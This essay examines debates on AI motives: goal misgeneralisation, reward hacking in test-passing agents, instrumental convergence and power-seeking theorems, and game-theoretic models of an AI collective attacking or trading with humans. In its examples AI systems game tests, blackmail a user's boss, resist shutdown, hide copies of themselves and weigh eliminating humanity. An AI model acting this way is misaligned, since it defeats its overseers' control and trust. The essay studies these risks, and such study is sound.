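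In Heylighen's view, values solve the frame problem. Hunger, fear and curiosity direct an animal's attention to the few things that matter to it. A language model learns what is relevant from human text, because it is trained to predict what people would write next, and what people write reflects what they approve of. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with something like "morally wrong" and practically never with "a type of motor sport". Asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not propose human flesh as a raw material, however intelligent it becomes, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He also uses the frame problem to argue against instrumental convergence.

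If he is right, a collective of language models would find the idea of killing humanity about as repellent as most human authors do. There are several reasons to doubt that the argument supports this conclusion.

The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but not that it needs human values to do so. Modern chess programs use neural networks to evaluate positions quickly, and they pick out promising moves better than any human, based only on what helps them win. A system trained for some other goal could be equally good at picking out what is relevant to that goal. So Heylighen may be right about how today's language models became useful, but he has not shown that a more intelligent system must keep the values they started with.

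Human writing is also less wholesome than the argument requires, since it includes crime novels, war memoirs and propaganda. Heylighen says that the texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or for overthrowing a government, and that public documents usually condemn such things. But a model that has learned to continue any text has learned to continue a villain's speech, and it may do so when the situation resembles the villain's. Even the values of ordinary authors offer limited reassurance, because people who sincerely believed that killing was wrong have often made exceptions for outsiders.

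The most important doubt is whether a model that can recite human values also acts on them. Asking a model to complete a sentence about murder tests only what it knows about human opinion. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI system whose user is about to lose a job. The system might search for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning training that teaches the system to refuse. But guardrails would be unnecessary if harmful steps were always as improbable as the use of human flesh in the paperclip factory. The example suggests that a task can sometimes outweigh the values a model has learned from text.

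He replies that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning, and that people can watch and retrain a model more easily than a human being. Better moral reasoning again affects what models can work out. To learn what they would do, researchers have to put them in situations where the task and the values conflict.

### Aims that training produces by accident

Heylighen's account best fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict human text. Developers then train the model further on tasks, but they never write an aim into it. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

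Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this fact. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes the result of training as a "mostly-working answer" that no engineer chose on purpose. An aim can go wrong here in two ways that need different remedies.

Reward misspecification occurs when the score does not measure what the developers want. Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs faulty programs, and it scores each repair by how many of ten automatic tests the program then passes. In one attempt the agent fixes the real fault, but the program passes only nine tests because of an unrelated problem. In another the agent leaves the fault alone and adds lines that recognise each test and print the expected answer, so the program passes all ten. Training reinforces the behaviour that scored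 higher, and after thousands of such tasks the company has trained an agent to cheat. Heylighen takes this problem seriously and compares it to judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which leads them to publish more papers of lower quality.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the score is right but the system learns a different aim that happened to match it during training. Suppose the company now pays experts to check every program, and they reward only real repairs. In all the training tasks the tests are accurate, so a program passes its tests exactly when it works. An agent that wants programs to work and an agent that wants tests to pass will behave the same way and earn the same rewards, so the company cannot tell from the scores which one it has trained. Later a customer hands over a working program with one mistaken test. An agent that wants programs to work will report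 the mistake, but an agent that wants tests to pass will break the program to make the test pass.

A better score would fix the first company's problem but not the second's, because the second company's score was already right. The second company needs more varied training tasks, including some with mistaken tests, and it may not realise that this kind of variation is missing.

Both problems could become much more dangerous in a more powerful system. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system told to maximise human happiness, which it measured by counting smiles. The easiest way to get a high count would be to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives an example closer to real training, in which human feedback forms part of the reward. A system that pursued the reward itself might kidnap people and force them to give positive feedback.

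Critics have replied that a system which mistook smiling faces for happiness would hardly be intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, accept that a capable AI system would know exactly what its operators meant, but worry that it would not care. Similarly, a salesman may know that his bonus scheme is meant to reward satisfying customers and still sell them things they don't need. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a related warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia, he is concerned that models earn rewards for scoring well whether or not they help anyone, and that they are learning to game their grading.

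The case that AI systems would have unintended aims is much stronger than the case that those aims would be lethal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one that did would be lethally dangerous. But the agent that wants tests to pass has an aim nobody intended, and it might be content once they pass. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended aims could take little to satisfy. If an AI system wants a high score from its grader, for example, the developers can give it one. An aim threatens humanity only if it has no stopping point, as when a system wants ever more reward or wants to ensure that nobody can ever take its reward away.

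Researchers also disagree about how strange the accidental aims would be. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants and yet produced people who use contraception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, points out that our ancestors could not aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as goodness from human text, so training could turn those concepts into aims. Training also resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild, since developers can see the results and change what they reward.

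Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, adds that it has not been very hard to turn models into reasonably good assistants. Many people took the weird behaviour of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign of alien motives. He argues that these people should also count it as evidence against such motives when later chatbots do not behave that way.

This weakens the comparison with evolution, but the problem remains. The program-repairing agent may have had the concepts of both a working program and a passed test, but its training did not favor aiming at one over the other.

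### Whether long tasks create drives

A language model that answers questions does nothing when the power fails, but an agent that works for a month is in a different position. Suppose developers train agents on month-long tasks and reward only finished work. Some agents use up their computing budget halfway through or lose their files. Others watch the budget, keep backups and ask for more time before they need it. The careful agents finish more often, so training strengthens their habits. Even without fearing death, the agents would, after enough training, reliably do things that kept them running, and in that sense they would want to keep running.

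Heylighen could answer that these habits serve the user's task and end when it ends. That would be true of an agent that had learned to keep running until the job was done. But the agent always had a job to do during training, so training would have equally rewarded an agent that had learned to keep running whether or not it had a job, which would be another case of goal misgeneralisation. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by also rewarding agents for stopping when told to, though how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

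A collective can sustain an aim more easily than a single model can. Heylighen stresses that a language model is inactive between requests, and that if someone deletes a conversation, the model retains nothing of it. In a team of thousands of agents with a shared database, however, some member is always at work, and each new member reads the plans that earlier members left. The collective could therefore keep pursuing an aim that none of its members would have had starting afresh.

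### Feelings, lawnmowers and chess

One common mistake in imagining the motives of AI systems is anthropomorphism, which means treating a system as if it were human. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines whose covers showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably found the women attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would. Predicting that AI agents will take revenge on us for making them work without pay is the same kind of mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that prediction, even though it supports their conclusion, because a system can be highly intelligent without the mechanisms that make humans resentful.

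People make this mistake easily because, as Heylighen explains, humans evolved to suspect a mind behind any ambiguous event, since it was safer to imagine an enemy than to overlook one. In the 1960s, a simple program called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Some users grew attached to it and asked to talk to it in private.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite mistake mechanomorphism, which is treating a system as a "mere machine". Some people who make it imagine AI destroying humanity like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that anyone would object. Others believe that a machine cannot really pursue anything. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov declared that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 it won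 their match. Deep Blue searched through possible moves for ones that led to a win, without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself. An opponent who assumed that it couldn't pursue a win would have lost faster.

Pinker's remark about alpha males is a fair criticism of anthropomorphism in some popular stories about AI. Heylighen comes close to the opposite mistake when he infers that AI has no motive to exterminate anyone because it has no biological drive. Deep Blue had no biological drive either, but it captured pieces whenever doing so helped it win.

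Yudkowsky and Soares may themselves be anthropomorphising AI. The engineer Eric Drexler criticises AI safety research for assuming that every sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a struggle to survive. He notes that even the theorist's "rational agent" began as an idealised model of a human being. AI systems could turn out like that, but they don't have to, and treating the possibility as inevitable narrows the problem too early. His point applies especially to collectives, many of which will have no single point of view.

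### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as follows. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives. The world such a system would most prefer would be worthless by human standards. A superintelligent system would be able to take over and create that world, so building one with current methods would lead to disaster. Carlsmith is unsure whether the drives will be that strange, and he denies that disaster follows even if they are.

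His reason, set out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is that developers do not have to build systems with long-term aims that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. If a system did have such aims and the power to carry them out, both strange motives and human-like motives with small flaws would be a serious problem. A system with narrower aims does not need its motives to be nearly so exact. A lorry driver may have a bizarre idea of the perfect world and still deliver the groceries, because the job does not involve remaking the world and the driver is not trying to. On this view, the most important questions are how far a system's aims reach and whether it respects limits on how it pursues them.

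This reply is strongest for systems at what Carlsmith calls intermediate levels of capability, which he thinks human researchers are most directly responsible for making safe. It is less reassuring about a superintelligent collective, partly because people may deliberately give one far-reaching aims. A company that orders its agents to maximise its market share over the next twenty years has given them a long-term aim without specifying how much is enough. The agents could inherit ordinary human ambitions from their owners and still have reasons to remove other people as obstacles.

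## Testing the argument that humans would be in the way

Many people who fear a superintelligent collective think its final goal hardly matters. They argue that humans would be in its way whether it wanted to gain market share, count sand or do anything else, because people hold resources it could use and can interfere with its plans. If they are right, we can predict a conflict without knowing what the collective wants.

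We can often guess what methods someone will use without knowing their goals. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* imagines a visitor to a distant planet who finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The visitor can't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but can guess that somebody built the structure for a purpose, because moving materials and power efficiently helps with making almost anything. It is much safer, though, to infer that the builders needed pipes than that they wiped out whoever lived there before them.

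### How the argument runs

Stephen Omohundro published an early version of this argument in 2008. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a robot that plays chess. Omohundro wrote that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because being switched off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he was predicting what would happen if designers did nothing to prevent it.

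Bostrom built on this work and listed five instrumental goals that would serve almost any final goal: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He argued that even a small final goal could lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but an agent with no better use for the resources would keep checking. This gives some reason to doubt that agents with modest aims would stop once they had achieved them. However, the argument works only if the agent loses nothing by getting the extra resources, and it could lose a lot by fighting humanity for them.

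Bostrom concluded that an agent with a goal like calculating digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats to itself. It might cooperate with people as long as that served its goal. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would change its behaviour at once.

Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, describe three ways humans would suffer. A superintelligent system could put the sunlight, water, air and land that people depend on to other uses. People could also threaten the system, for example by building another with different goals. Even a system that no one could threaten might build machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. They compare the system's attitude towards humans to that of builders towards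 crabgrass on a construction site. In the third case humanity would die out as a side effect, so a motive for eliminating people has to come from the resources they depend on or the threat they might pose.

All these writers rely on the idea that power is useful for "almost any" or "a wide variety of" goals. That sounds right, but they reach it by thinking of examples, and someone else could think of different ones.

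### A proof about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the examples with a proof. Critics had suggested that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues asked whether the layout of an agent's surroundings could produce this tendency, whatever the agent was like inside.

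Their agent moves between a limited number of states, the situations it can be in. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how much the agent gets from being there. The agent always takes the route with the highest total reward. A discount rate between 0 and 1, called γ (gamma), sets how much it cares about later rewards. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine many different sets of rewards, work out how well a perfect planner could do from that state under each of them, and take the average:

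POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

They illustrate this with a tiny world. An agent stands at a junction with three exits and cannot come back once it has chosen one. The first exit leads to shutdown, a single state it can never leave. The second leads to a room on the left with two spots. The agent can stay at one of them for ever, but it can visit the other only on alternate steps. The third leads to a room on the right, also with two spots, where the agent can stay at either.

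Each state now gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle at the better of two spots, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. The average for the left-hand room is between these two. The table below gives the figures for a very patient agent, with the last column calculated from the same random rewards.

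| Exit | What the agent can do there | Power | How often this exit is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay in one state | 1/2 | 24% |
| Left-hand room | Stay at one spot, or alternate between two | 7/12 | 29% |
| Right-hand room | Stay at either of two spots | 2/3 | 47% |

An agent with random rewards would therefore avoid shutdown about three times out of four, even with no fear of death and no instruction to survive.

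These percentages assume that the rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't need this assumption because it relies on relabelling, which means keeping the same rewards but changing which state gets which. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the two spots in the right-hand room. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and a spot in the room gets it in the other four.

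The proof pairs up the cases. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of one particular spot in the room makes the room better. Every case that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the room, so shutdown is best in at most half of the cases. The room is also best when its other spot has the highest reward, and these cases have no partner on the shutdown side. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the relabellings, which the state with more options can't lose. The reasoning holds for any starting rewards.

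The margin grows with the number of options. If the agent could settle in any of 999 other places, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in one relabelling out of a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost will catch the player if it moves one way, but thousands of outcomes remain open if it moves the other way. Avoiding the ghost is best under most sets of rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

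The result is not true by definition, as a counterexample in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows. In one small world, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is the best one for two-thirds of random rewards. Gaining power can take an agent off the direct route to its reward. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the world's layout, and the theorem covers layouts where it usually is.

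Real AI systems plan imperfectly and see only part of their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the work to agents that choose in other ways, including ones that learn as they go. The tiny world also contains no humans, which is a more serious gap for our purposes. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

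### The distance between useful and catastrophic

Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few of them would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to show how much the argument leaves out. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
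2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

In a single sentence, Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence goes from power being useful to agents pursuing it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He wants money, for example, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue power may not want much of it, just as many people ask for a pay rise but hardly any want to rule the world.

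*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions even the claim that power would help an AI promote its goals. It argues that this claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on "fit", do not support the conclusions that AI would be dangerous. Most critics grant that power is useful and concentrate on what follows from that.

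Defenders usually appeal to misalignment to explain why an agent would cause a catastrophe just because doing so was useful. They say an agent with the wrong values would lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad replies that mild misalignment, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, would not be enough. To be willing to disempower humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about the harm, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. He thinks today's evidence falls well short of showing this. One of his cases is a real failure in a very simple system, where researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it learned to collect keys and ignore chests.

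He also gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply is weak evidence for the same reason as Heylighen's unfinished sentence about killing innocent people, because it tests whether a model can identify what people would approve of. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. They need evidence that an agent would both lack scruples and want a great deal, and the fact that power is useful is not evidence of either.

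### Dreamland and other objections to the proof

Could the theorem supply what the informal argument lacks? Thorstad gives three reasons to think not.

Thorstad first questions the theorem's relevance. He reads the theorem as being about whether an agent would resist shutdown. That matters if the agent is already trying to disempower humanity, because we couldn't easily stop it by switching it off, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to try. He adds that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

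This is mostly right, though it understates what the theorem covers. An agent that wanted only to save whales would have the same reason to avoid shutdown as an agent that wanted to harm us. If its operators tried to turn it off, they would be in conflict with it even though neither side had a dangerous goal. But that conflict need not involve the rest of humanity. The agent might hide a copy of itself or persuade its operators to leave it running. To conclude that the conflict would lead to catastrophe, we would have to show that the agent could not feel safe until everyone had lost control, which the theorem does not address.

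Thorstad's most inventive objection changes the tiny world slightly. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the right-hand room has two spots, the highest reward among these 100 states will be in Dreamland in 98 out of every 100 relabellings. By the same reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect nearly all of them to enter Dreamland and count sheep.

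Defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways, and Thorstad thinks both create problems for them. They can accept the conclusion, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and so would not prefer Dreamland to shutdown. In that case, we can no longer predict what an agent will do from the number of states on each side.

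Telling agents about Dreamland probably wouldn't work. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any of the 98 states, so it has no use for the extra choice. A better response is to count only differences the agent cares about as options. This rescues part of the theorem. A paperclip maker cares about a vast number of differences in the outside world and would lose nearly all of them by shutting down. But an agent that wants to prove one conjecture may care about hardly anything once the proof is finished, and would then lose little by shutting down. So we can't count an agent's options until we know something about its goal, and the argument was supposed to work without knowing that.

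Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her, but if we swapped the values he places on these outcomes, he would gladly rob her. Because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That does not make him likely to become one, because the values he got from his upbringing were not random.

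Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, noting that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice. They count each relabelling equally, which doesn't estimate how often people will build agents with the corresponding goals. However, the objection doesn't show that AI systems are safe. In the earlier example of the agent that repairs programs, training rewarded two different aims equally, so the developers could not rely on it to produce the right one. A forecast needs evidence about training, which a count of conceivable goals can't replace.

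### Predicting an agent whose goals we don't know

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks these criticisms show gaps in the case for instrumental convergence but don't amount to a case against it. Working from an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, he tries to establish how much of the thesis follows from very few assumptions.

He pictures life as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so he picks one at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling any out. He assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and chooses whatever has the best result on average.

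The thesis holds in two cases. If a choice keeps every option the agent already had and adds new ones, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If a choice widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, practically every such agent will take it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits the first case, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it.

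Real choices are rarely so generous. A politician who runs for president gains some options and loses others, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney proves that in cases like this there is often no answer to the question of which path a random agent would prefer. Imagine a choice between two offers that affect ten possible outcomes:

- With the veto, the agent strikes out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
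- With the boost, the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 25%, and the other nine share the rest equally.

An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine will take the veto, because it rules that outcome out, whereas the boost would leave about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the boost, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% from the veto. Neither offer brings more power in general, because easily satisfied agents want protection from the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of the best one.

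The one important exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes the veto, the boost and everything else an agent could want, so no agent of the kind he describes would rank anything above it. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If an agent had a good chance of getting it, we could predict, without knowing the agent's goal, that it would be tempted, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require a large sacrifice.

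Tarsney does not claim that this makes AI agents dangerous, and he leaves open whether they will have anything like random goals. He also points out that seeking power need not mean taking it from others. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so obliging that they would agree to any topping another named. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. People fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Humans would not give way on everything, but an agent can gain a great deal of power over disease or the weather without taking any from us.

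### Biases that pull in different directions

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also gives an imaginary agent, Sia, random desires and asks what she would do. He finds only biases in her choices, which make some options somewhat more likely but don't rule out the others. She leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later.

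Gallow's conclusion about survival is weaker than Tarsney's. In a passage that Clark quotes, Gallow writes that "we should not give better than even odds" to Sia making choices that promote her own survival. The biases can also conflict. In reply to a reader, Gallow explained that Sia is biased towards a choice that opens up many later choices because it gives her more plans to pick from, but also biased against it because it makes the future less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case the reader described.

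One can object to how Gallow makes the desires random. In his set-up, how much Sia likes one possible world is no guide to how much she will like another. With real goals, similar outcomes are about equally desirable. Someone who is delighted with a million paperclips, for example, will be about as delighted with a million and one. Agents with goals like this may have a much stronger tendency to seek resources than Sia does. But the objection supports Gallow's wider point, since it means that we have to know what kind of goals agents have before we can say how strong the tendency is.

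It is also unclear what Sia's biases would mean for humans. People are unpredictable, so an agent that wanted to leave less to chance might want to control or remove them. But a war against them would also be unpredictable. Thorstad mentions another suggestion from Gallow, that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Her bias towards keeping her desires seems more threatening, because people who can retrain an AI system can change what it wants. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. For example, a student who no longer wants to be a doctor is not irrational to skip her anatomy lectures. Defenders of instrumental convergence have in mind an agent that still has the goal. If the student still wants to be a doctor, taking a pill that would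 remove the ambition looks like a strange way to pursue it.

### Applying the argument to a collective

Tarsney's exception for near-absolute power matters most here, because a superintelligent collective is more likely than anything else to come close to absolute power. How close it would get depends on what kind of collective it is.

A mixed population of agents that serve rival owners looks much like the world we already have. No member can expect to control everything, and any member that tried would face resistance from the rest. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do in such a world. Bostrom similarly conceded in 2012 that the presence of other agents of similar power complicates the thesis in ways nobody yet fully understood. An agent's main obstacle might well be another AI agent, which would control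 more computing power than most people do and react much faster.

A tightly organised group agent with a long lead over everyone else, however, could have a real chance of near-absolute power, so we could expect it to be tempted to pursue that power. But this prediction assumes that the group has consistent preferences and acts on them. The three agents that voted on removing humans reached opposite decisions depending on the voting procedure, and a collective like that might not reliably pursue anything, including power. A group with one lead agent, or one made up of identical copies with the same information, fits the assumption better.

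Survival also means something different for a collective. Switching off one of a thousand copies barely slows the project down, and the copy has little reason to object. Bostrom noted that software agents can duplicate themselves so easily that survival as a particular program may not matter much to them. They would have more reason to protect the goal, which other copies can carry on. Almost none of the world's eight billion people could stop or retrain the whole collective at once, so the people in its way would be the few who could, such as the staff of the company that trained the model or a government that could cut power to the data centres.

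Humans are most dangerous to a collective while it is too weak to remove them, and it has less to fear from them as it grows strong enough to do so. Bensinger and colleagues would answer that people could still build a rival system, so the collective would be safer with them gone. This is a fair point as long as people have the chips, electricity and freedom to build one. A collective that already controlled these things would have little to fear from people, and its main reason to want them gone would be the resources they use.

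### Heylighen's endless list of obstacles

Heylighen thinks the idea of an agent that removes the obstacles to its goal is confused, because no agent could ever finish the job, however intelligent it was. A superintelligent system that tried to remove everything that might get in the way of making paperclips would have to deal with every human alive or yet to be born, and also with hazards such as hurricanes, rust, termites and late deliveries. Its remedies would interfere with one another. If it replaced wooden beams with metal ones to keep out termites, it would have more trouble with rust, and if it replaced the metal with concrete, the concrete could decay.

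The obvious reply is that an agent could deal with its largest obstacle and tolerate the rest, without first identifying them all. A farmer who loses half the crop to deer can put up a fence without listing every other pest. Nor would an agent need a superhuman search to notice humans. A system that has learned from human writing would already have information about who owns the power stations and who can turn off its computers. Unlike obstacles such as rust, people can also see what an agent is doing and try to stop it.

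This reply defeats the objection about lists, but anyone who makes it has to show that humans are the largest obstacle, or at least a large enough one to be worth removing. The tide, for example, might hinder an agent that counts the sand on Boracay more than humans would.

Heylighen's deeper objection is to the idea of an agent with one overriding goal. He argues that living things have many values, which often conflict, and that this keeps them from going to extremes. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint but later remembers wanting to lose weight. He thinks language models have picked up a similar mix of values from human writing, and that a system forced to care about a single goal would be less flexible and therefore less intelligent. Thorstad gives much the same explanation for why he does not rob banks.

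The point is a strong one for a single model that answers questions, but a collective could lose this protection through the way people organise it. Suppose a company splits a job among a thousand agents and keeps only the plans that score highest on one measure, such as profit. Each agent may have a healthy mixture of values, but the company will tend to discard plans that sacrifice some profit to those values. The collective would then act more like a single-minded optimiser than any of its members would alone. How much more depends on whether the agents are free to refuse, and on whether anyone checks the winning plans for anything besides the score.

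### Questions to ask when someone calls humans an obstacle

A reader should want answers to several questions before accepting a typical, plausible-sounding argument such as "A superintelligent collective would need enormous amounts of electricity, so humans would be an obstacle."

- **What is the electricity for?** A collective that wants to prove one theorem needs a limited amount for a limited time. One that wants as many proofs as possible always has a use for more.
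- **Whose aim is it?** If the agents work for rival companies, each of them wants electricity for its own work, and they are obstacles to one another as well.
- **Which humans are in the way, and what are they doing?** A grid operator who can cut off a data centre is in a very different position from a family that uses a little power to boil a kettle.
- **How much would the collective gain if they were gone?** The answer should be compared with what it would gain by dealing with its other problems, such as a shortage of chips or power stations.
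- **When would they be in the way?** People who could stop the collective in its first year may be unable to affect it in its tenth.
- **What else does the collective care about?** Even a small concern for human life could outweigh a small gain in electricity.
- **How does the speaker know?** A count of all the goals an agent could possibly have is weak evidence. Facts about how people trained this collective, and how it has behaved when people stood between it and something it wanted, are much better.

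## Comparing elimination with trade, deterrence and leaving humans alone

Even if humans obstruct a superintelligent collective's aims, killing them might not be its best response. Neighbours who dispute a boundary nearly always go to court, split the land or put up a fence, because a fight would do them more harm than the land is worth. The collective would also have alternatives, such as trade, deterrence and leaving humans alone, and anyone who predicts elimination has to explain why it would reject them.

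### When attacking is worth more than peace

A simple rule helps with the comparison. Let total victory be worth 1 to the collective and defeat be worth 0. Peace gives it some share in between, because it gets part of what it wants. It does better by attacking if:

chance of winning − cost of fighting > share available in peace

Suppose the collective has a 0.9 chance of winning, and would lose 0.1 in chips, power stations and time by fighting. Attacking is then worth 0.8. The collective should attack if humans restrict it so tightly that peace is worth only 0.6, but it should keep the peace if peace is worth 0.95, even though it would probably win a war.

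Humans have a 0.1 chance of winning and face the same cost, so war is worth nothing to them and they should prefer any deal that leaves them something. Every deal that gives the collective between 0.8 and 1 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. War is then worth 40% to each, which leaves 20% to bargain over.

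But either side might break the deal. Humans could promise the collective a generous share and switch it off a year later, or the collective could accept and attack once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody left to bring a case. A shifting balance of power makes this worse. If the collective's chances of winning a conflict improve every month, it has a reason to wait, and humans who notice have a reason to strike first. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's similar fear of the growth of Athens.

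The rule also doesn't specify what victory involves. The collective could take control without killing anyone, so people who predict elimination have to show that killing humans would help it win or that it would gain from killing them afterwards.

### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think today's law pushes capable AI systems towards conflict with humans. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to replace it if it is even partly misaligned, because a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80%. A system that expects to be deleted has little to gain from peace. Since police and governments would back the owner, the system's opponents could include most of humanity.

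They describe the situation as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

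Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. They would have got 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Courts can enforce a small deal like this, although they could not enforce a peace treaty. In the model, each deal earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking.

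That result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. They also keep the gain from attacking fixed, although trade makes the world richer and so leaves more to seize. Their numbers are only illustrative, so these points do not refute the proposal, but trade protects humans only while the collective expects more from future deals than from taking what humans have.

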